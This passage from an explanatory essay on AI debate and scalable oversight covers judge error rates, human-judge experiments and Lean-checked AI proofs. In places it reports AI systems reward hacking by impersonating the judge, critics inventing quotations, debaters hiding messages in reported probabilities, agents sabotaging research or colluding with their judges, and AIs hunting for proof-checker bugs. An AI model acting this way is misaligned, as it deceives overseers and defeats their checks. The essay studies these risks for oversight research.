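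Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination and saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the question. During the debate, anyone can ask Cliff whether a question is in the set, and he returns to the saved state after each answer. To check that the set isn't too big, the judge asks Cliff about a random sample of questions. If ε is 1 per cent, Cliff should say that about ten questions in a sample of 1,000 are in the set.

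Cliff would have to work out a great deal before he knew where the debate would go. Irving considers building the set gradually, but the same question can come up in different parts of an argument tree, which makes it hard to divide Bob's allowance between branches. It is also less clear what the protocol achieves when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then use only sets he can describe efficiently.

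### Which questions the error rate covers

A statement such as "people are wrong on 1 per cent of questions" means little unless it specifies which questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters put to the judge.

Trained debaters can seek out the judge's mistakes, so the judge's error rate can be much higher on the questions that end debates than on ordinary questions. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of a million ordinary questions, every debate could end on one of the 10,000 they get wrong.

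AI systems may also raise questions that people have no practice with. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that gives a test file a name from which the model under test can learn that it is being tested for scheming. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

Bob could in theory use his power to correct all 10,000 errors if his allowance also covers 1 per cent of the million ordinary questions. But he could then overwrite 10,000 answers in a single debate. If the argument tree had 5,000 leaves, he could overwrite every one and defeat any claim, true or false.

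Wei Dai made a similar point in a comment on the proposal. Suppose the debate is about whether a certain program will ever stop, and the allowance covers questions about all possible programs. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice could then win only with a proof that didn't depend on the judge's answers.

Developers could instead set the allowance as a share of the questions that debates reach. They can identify these questions by watching trained debaters, whereas nobody has a list of the questions people normally meet. But a low error rate on these questions is a much stronger assumption than a low error rate on the ones people normally meet, because the debaters have had a strong incentive to find the judge's weak points. Further training can also change which questions debates reach, making earlier measurements out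 of date.

Wei Dai also objected that nobody can measure ε without knowing the right answers, which are unavailable for many important questions. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare these with the ordinary judge's answers. Or they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

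The comparison with experts would detect haste and ignorance, but not a bias that the experts share. Raising ε until progress stops shows how much error the developers can guard against while still making progress, but the judges may make more errors than that. So the objection still applies to questions where even the best available judges may be wrong.

Another commenter thought a single error rate was too simple a model of people. Tiredness and hurry tend to cause fairly random mistakes, whereas manipulation causes mistakes in a direction the manipulator chooses.

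### A reviewer who sometimes slips

Irving's proposal deals with people whose beliefs are wrong. Zhang and colleagues built their model around a reviewer who knows exactly how to check something but can still misread a line.

In their conference example, the organiser reviews an AI's schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements against the records, and rejects the schedule at the first failed check. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, checking whether Lee's sessions overlap exposes the conflict, whatever the AI says about it.

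Suppose there are 20 requirements, and a bad schedule breaks just one. Each random check has a 95 per cent chance of missing the conflict, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 per cent:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

Now suppose that when a requirement holds, the organiser wrongly fails it 1 per cent of the time. A correct schedule then passes all 59 checks only about 55 per cent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55. If the organiser can also pass a real conflict by mistake at the same rate, they need 60 checks to meet the 5 per cent target.

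Other ways of reviewing the same schedule do much better. The figures below assume that slips are independent and happen on 1 per cent of checks, in either direction:

| Review | Chance of accepting a schedule with one conflict | Chance of accepting a correct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random checks | At most 4.8% | 55% |
| 60 random checks, with a second person confirming each failure | At most 4.9% | 99% |
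| Each of the 20 requirements once | At most 1% | 82% |
| Each requirement once, with a second person confirming each failure | At most 2% | 99.8% |

The second person helps so much because the slips are random. If the records gave times in a format that everyone misread, both people would make the same mistake.

With only 20 requirements, checking them all is clearly better than sampling. Sampling is meant for lists too long to read, but a single conflict is even harder to find in a longer list. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly. The schedule must pass 332 checks to reach the 5 per cent target, and if every slip caused a rejection, a correct schedule would pass them all less than once in a quadrillion reviews. Random checks by a fallible person therefore work best when a false claim breaks many requirements.

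Zhang and colleagues also let the reviewer follow up anything that looks suspicious, but they don't count these questions towards acceptance because the AI's answers may have steered the reviewer towards them. If only one question in five is random, the number of passed checks needed for acceptance rises from 332 to 1,663.

### When many small checks beat one large one

In the general model, q is the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. The chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly is at least c, and the chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs is at least a. If these stay the same throughout, then after n checks

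- a false claim has passed them all with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ
- a true claim has passed them all with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

As the number of checks, n, grows, the chances of accepting a false claim and of accepting a true one both fall. A review must therefore be long enough to meet the limit on accepting false claims and short enough to meet the limit on rejecting true ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both limits, but no length does in the 100-requirement schedule.

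Splitting a review into small checks gives a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake, and each check gets a smaller share of the reviewer's effort. The split is worthwhile only if the small checks are so much easier that people do them far more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B, to get C. The reviewer could redo the whole multiplication, or could pick a random vector t of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and check whether the result equals C times t. If C is wrong, this check catches the error at least half the time.

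Suppose a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort should accept at most 5 per cent of wrong answers and at least 90 per cent of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that a reviewer who redoes the multiplication gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time. A wrong answer could then get through 6.2 per cent of the time, which misses the first target. With five of the smaller checks, the reviewer would accept 3.3 per cent of wrong answers and 91.1 per cent of correct ones, which meets both targets.

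The result depends on how hard the full multiplication is. If the full multiplication demands half as much from the reviewer as assumed, it also meets both targets, with 3.4 per cent false acceptance and 96.6 per cent true acceptance. More reviewer expertise can remove the advantage of small checks in the same way. Zhang and colleagues chose these values for illustration and point out that nobody has tested whether people can do such checks reliably.

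The model also needs c to hold however the AI behaves. An AI could give accurate records in an order that makes them hard to compare, so a reviewer's average success rate isn't enough to establish c.

Zhang and colleagues ran related simulations with language models in both roles, though without the formal acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67 per cent of the right first answers without a revision, and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right ones and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. Its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right, possibly because it could challenge only what it partly understood.

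### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

A wrong verdict during training can do more damage than one in a review, because the debaters learn from verdicts what the right answers are. Lechner and colleagues studied how far the damage spreads when the two debaters cooperate to get as much as possible out of the judge.

In one of their examples, the right answer to every question is the same, either always "yes" or always "no", but the debaters don't know which. Each question has four possible debates, three that lead the judge to the right verdict and one that leads to the wrong verdict. The debaters can't tell in advance which one to avoid. If the judge is reliable in this sense, the debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

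Now suppose that something corrupts a third of the verdicts, chosen at random, and that a corrupted verdict is always the wrong answer. The debaters then hear the right answer with probability

⅔ × ¾ = ½.

The verdicts are now as random as coin tosses and carry no information. Over 300 questions, an average of 100 corrupted verdicts leads to an average of 150 mistakes. A learner in ordinary online learning, which sees the correct answer after each guess, would make far fewer mistakes. If someone falsified a third of those answers, it would still see the right one twice as often as the wrong one, and would soon settle on it.

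Much of the harm comes from the errors all being in the same direction. If the corrupted verdicts were random instead of always wrong, the debaters would get the right answer two-thirds of the time and could still learn it.

Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes when every verdict is faithful, and let k be the number of corrupted verdicts. Lechner and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for every d there are problems in which every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows as d × k. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, so the number of mistakes need not grow faster than d × k.

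In ordinary online learning, the corresponding number of mistakes is at most about

k + √(kL) + L,

apart from constant factors on the last two terms, where L plays the role of d. With d and L both equal to 10 and k equal to 1,000, this comes to about 1,110 mistakes, while the debate bound is on the order of 10,000. As training goes on, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the rate at which the feedback is wrong. In debate it may stay many times higher.

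The results differ because the debaters never find out whether their answer was right. They get only the judge's verdict on their own debate, so they have no other way to tell when a verdict has misled them. The lower bound concerns the worst case for certain problems, and the judge's errors may do less damage in real training. But it means there is no general guarantee that a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time will produce a model that is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

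### Steering a judge with accurate reports

A judge can also reach the right verdict while forming other beliefs that a debater chose for them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several honest ways to win. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can prove the bridge is unsafe using only evidence that hints at neglect. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the choice of evidence may influence what the judge later decides about maintenance.

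Their theorems cover a narrower case than framing. They use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob may object if it is too far from the truth. Because nobody can estimate a probability exactly, the rules have to tolerate small differences. Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message by reporting slightly high at every step for "yes" and slightly low for "no".

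Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts barely affect Alice's chance of winning, but the information they carry grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, until the message is largely revealed. In the most favourable case for Alice, the guarantee holds for shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. Shifts that small would take on the order of six million steps to reveal much, so this channel matters only in very long computations. A person choosing between pieces of evidence about a bridge has far more freedom than that, but the theorems don't measure how that freedom affects human beliefs.

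They also suggest a partial remedy that lets Bob object when Alice's reports lean the same way over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Looking at 10,000 steps together can reveal a lean about 100 times smaller than looking at one step can. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while an Alice who keeps leaning beyond the threshold wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the test can detect only a steady lean in the reported numbers, not a one-sided choice of evidence.

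### What a safety case asks of its judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show if they relied on debate, and say that nobody can yet make the argument convincingly.

One proposal involves an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. Debate is supposed to keep the agent's error rate low, both during its initial training and as training continues while it works.

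This setting is meant to be forgiving. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements, and they argue that a few bad actions couldn't cause a catastrophe even if each remaining error were as harmful as possible. They expect random judging errors to average out during training, so their demands concern systematic error:

- **People compared with reality.** The human judges must have only a limited amount of systematic error on the questions that debates put to them.
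- **The model compared with people.** A model will stand in for the judges most of the time, and it must have only a limited amount of systematic error in predicting their verdicts.

The two kinds of error can add up. If people are systematically wrong on 1 per cent of the questions and the model misrepresents their answers on another 1 per cent, up to 2 per cent of the verdicts may be wrong.

The model standing in for people might also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging. Buhl and colleagues think this is easier to rule out because the stand-in doesn't need superhuman abilities. Developers could use a model that tests show is too weak to plan such a deception.

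One proposal includes a stricter check for the agent's final papers, which must each survive several separate debates. If a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each debate and the results are independent, its chance of surviving five is 1 in 100,000. But if the paper relies on a mistake that all the judges share, it may be as likely to survive all five debates as to survive one.

Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, though they still expect ordinary errors of reasoning. Irving is more worried about automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with scalable oversight, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A judge with that bias would be too generous to the papers used to decide whether the next system is safe.

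Buhl and colleagues think getting good human input is among the hardest parts of their safety case. Developers could give judges better tools, choose the number and type of judges more carefully, or let debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge. To find out whether the errors are small enough, developers would run trial debates. In mathematics they could compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers. For those questions, developers could look for biases that psychologists have already described, but they would miss any still undiscovered. Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the systematic error would have to be.

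## Experiments with human judges

The trial debates that Buhl and colleagues propose need questions that experts can answer but the judges can't answer alone. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. An oversight method succeeds if it brings the judges' accuracy closer to the experts'. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that repeatable tests of this kind are hard to build. Many researchers have therefore used a substitute, in which the debaters have read a short story and the judge hasn't.

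### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The judge saw one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and each debater defended one. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

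The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended it to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, which may reward a model for making something false sound true.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question but had GPT-4-Turbo do the arguing. For each turn it wrote 16 versions, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges had come through a training and selection phase and gave 953 verdicts in the final test. In both studies, judges chose between two answers:

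| Who argued and who judged | Without an adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 50% by guessing | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 50% by guessing | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, a language model judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

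When GPT-4 was the debater in a 2023 experiment, debate made no significant difference to judges' accuracy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence as people did and often repeated itself. It also deceived judges less often than people did. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

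Better advisers may therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with model judges, whose accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the model judge in that study was too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. In a later study with a better-calibrated model judge, accuracy still rose significantly with the advisers' skill under debate but not under consultancy.

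Judges in the human debates reached about two dozen wrong verdicts. In 46 per cent of these, the honest debater had left out important evidence, which is a failure to find flaws. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument, which is a failure of judgement. Some debates had both problems. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer a lie.

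Even very confident judges made mistakes. When judges in the human debates were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges did better and were right on 94 per cent of the questions where they were at least 75 per cent sure. Those made up 65 per cent of all the questions.

### What a quotation can't supply

The judges in these studies could have understood the passage, but they didn't have access to it. Suppose the question is why a captain turned back, and a debater quotes the sentence in which the captain finds the fuel tank empty. Any adult reader can see that the quotation settles the question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak participants differed only in their access to information.

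The choice of questions also ensured that people could check the answers. Both studies used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. At worst, a judge could have read the whole story in an hour or so, so the existence and length conditions held before any debate began. The experiments tested whether two opposed advisers would show the decisive passages to a judge who saw little of the story, an average of 3.5 per cent in Michael and colleagues' human debates. The results are good evidence about whether debate can locate a check, but they provide very little evidence about whether a check exists when no person could work out the answer.

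The results also depend on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Some real disputes have a similar source to quote, such as the library documentation in the pull request debate. But a model may also have learned things in training that no tool can quote. And a layperson who reads the short proof about 7-by-7 matrices already has every line of it, so quoting it would give them no new information.

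Debate has been less consistently useful when researchers didn't hide a text from the judge. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, weaker language models judged stronger ones on a range of tasks. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate brought no benefit on closed-book exams, including one with graduate-level science questions. One possible reason is that the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better at this than the judge.

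### Judges who lack the expertise

Recent experiments have come closer to testing a gap in ability between judges and AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued each side, citing reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

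Debate had its largest advantage among people with mainstream views, who were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 per cent of debates. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time, so a method can beat it mainly by doing less harm.

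*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people in which no text was hidden from the judges. The topics were little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

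The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after each read one debate, while consultancy produced no gain. The improvement was statistically significant, but the judges did only slightly better than chance. The debate group had also started about ten points below the consultancy group. If many of its first answers were unlucky guesses, some would have improved on a second attempt without any debate.

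Votes by groups of judges did better, rising from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Judges' confidence was a weaker guide than in the hidden-text debates. They were wrong in a quarter of the 28 per cent of verdicts they were most confident about. The missing expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks and judges also differed in several ways. But people seem to have more trouble knowing when they have been misled about a subject they don't understand.

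In everyday use, an adviser usually gives the answer it thinks is right, which is a much harder baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* reports a test with 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 also gave half of them research questions meant to help them test its answer.

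This guidance made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so accepting all its answers without any research would have worked just as well. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that, where GPT-4 was wrong, only 39 per cent of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

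The same work reanalysed a successful experiment from 2022, in which people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On exam questions that tested knowledge, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns of conversation, and those who didn't chat at all did best. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge where they could and trusted the model on the rest.

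### Critiques, explanations and evidence

A critique is roughly one side of a debate, because a model points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. CriticGPT (2024), a later model, looked for bugs in AI-written code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

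An AI's explanations can mislead people when the AI is wrong. In a fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), explanations from a language model helped people check claims faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's help cause this. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could search the web. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The AI judged 60.5 per cent of these correctly, while people without its help averaged 69.3 per cent. Nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's report.

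Only the AI's search results and selected quotations, shown without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3 per cent. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, and when the verdict was wrong, it did no harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall gain wasn't significant.

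One group saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored both reports. These raters could look things up, so they had less to gain from a debate than people who couldn't see the story.

The researchers then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about, and settled the rest by a majority vote of people who were shown evidence. Together they were right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. People can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, if they are directed to the cases where it is weak. But with practice, unaided raters improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent accuracy across the full set of sentences. The evidence then stopped helping, and the full report, with its verdict and confidence, made raters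 less accurate.

A larger study from October 2026 covers tasks closer to AI oversight, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They tested two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** The model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.
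- **Subtasks.** The model split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. This resembles recursive decomposition.

Overall accuracy barely changed. Majority verdicts from three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help, 61.7 per cent with candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with subtasks. But on the questions that the model got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with candidate answers, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with subtasks. With help, people were more accurate where the model was already right, but they made about two-fifths fewer of the corrections that made them useful as overseers.

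Shi and colleagues compared groups but did not establish that the help caused the difference, and its size varied between tasks. Still, the pattern matches the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found, and it shows a risk in recursive decomposition. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of giving their own. Splitting a question into easier pieces may not help much if each piece comes with an answer that people tend to accept.

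### Training a model to convince its judge

The models in those studies misled people by accident, but training on approval can reward models for misleading people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues, which showed that reward from human feedback can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually flawed.

An August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues followed this process with a model as the judge. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether each final answer was right, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

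With no opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when researchers used the true answers as the reward. It then stayed near its peak rather than collapsing. This matters more than the two-point gain, because developers can't tell when to stop training without known answers.

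The improvement levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. A possible reason comes from a related test in which they trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. An opponent can therefore meet the flaw-finding condition and still lose because the judge doesn't accept the flaw.

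Debate also needed a word limit on critiques. In early runs without one, they became much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

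The judge in the experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, whereas in the theory of debate the judge only has to check one small step. Exposing a bad step didn't show that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have had to solve the problem again to find out. Asking the solver to number its steps didn't help. Without a critic, accuracy with numbered steps peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly.

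### What model judges can show about people

Model judges can give far more verdicts than people can, so researchers can use them to study what happens when debaters are trained long enough to find a judge's weaknesses. None of the human debate experiments tested this, because the researchers didn't train debaters on people's verdicts. The results with model judges suggest that human judges might look reliable in a short trial but become much less reliable after debaters have trained against them for a long time. They don't show which weaknesses the debaters would find in people. Few people would accept a proof because it contained the words "The judge is convinced", but people might well trust a fluent explanation that agreed with what they already thought.

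Comparisons of accuracy don't establish how closely models resemble people. Khan and colleagues' human judges were more accurate than their model judges, but in Rahman and colleagues' study, models told to imitate particular people were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for real people.

Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate on accuracy depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of these models already knew far more of the answers than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from debate. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 per cent before the debate to 8.1 per cent after it. The model may have been following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments,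 which would make it a poor substitute for a person who sincerely holds a false belief.

The judge and debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also had similar designs and training data. A person judging a much more capable AI shares neither with it, and may fail in ways that a smaller model from the same family would not.

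## Computer-checked proofs that no person has read

People often misjudge arguments about subjects they don't understand. In mathematics they don't have to judge most of the argument, because a program can check every step of a proof, even one too long for anyone to read. This makes mathematics the clearest case of superhuman AI work that can be checked step by step.

### How a proof assistant works

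A formal proof includes every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, whereas an ordinary written proof leaves out steps that trained readers can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that formal proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

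A single step might go from "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even" to "n² is even". A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow one of Lean's fixed rules, so whoever wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable.

The composition condition holds here because a valid step from true statements always leads to a true statement. People can therefore split a problem into small pieces, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes, and combine the solutions, confident that each is correct. A new proof can also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

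Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and encodes information about the primes. The function is zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, which would limit how much the number of primes up to a given size could differ from its expected value.

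On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code had no comments and that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 24 working years.

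The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?** The statement says that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. (Zeta has no finite value at 1.) Experts had vetted this statement, which was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen it.
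2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it through Lean without errors and got the same proof file. This can take a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** An AI's code could redefine a familiar term, so that the final theorem looks right but means something else. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the same.
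4. **Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof as well. They worked from an exported data file, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to accept all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported file.

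People read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and programs checked the proof. In the days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Checking the checker

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The "disproof" exploited a bug in the kernel. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it.

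Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on proof assistants, doubted the value of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared relying on them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, drew a different conclusion. The false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the problem. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of those. This answers Paulson's objection fairly well, but only for checkers that are independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers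 had adapted that part from the official version.

By the time of the Riemann proof, Lean users also had con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. This guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the compiler, which turns the checker's code into a working program, has no relevant bugs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). To guard against compiler bugs, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

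Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, so AI models from the same family helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. That would be worrying if people had relied on con-leche alone, but nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's own kernel also accepted the Riemann proof.

A more general concern is that an AI under pressure to prove something might look for a bug in the proof checker instead of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, so a checker that was reliable when only people wrote proofs may not stay reliable.

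### Digesting a proof

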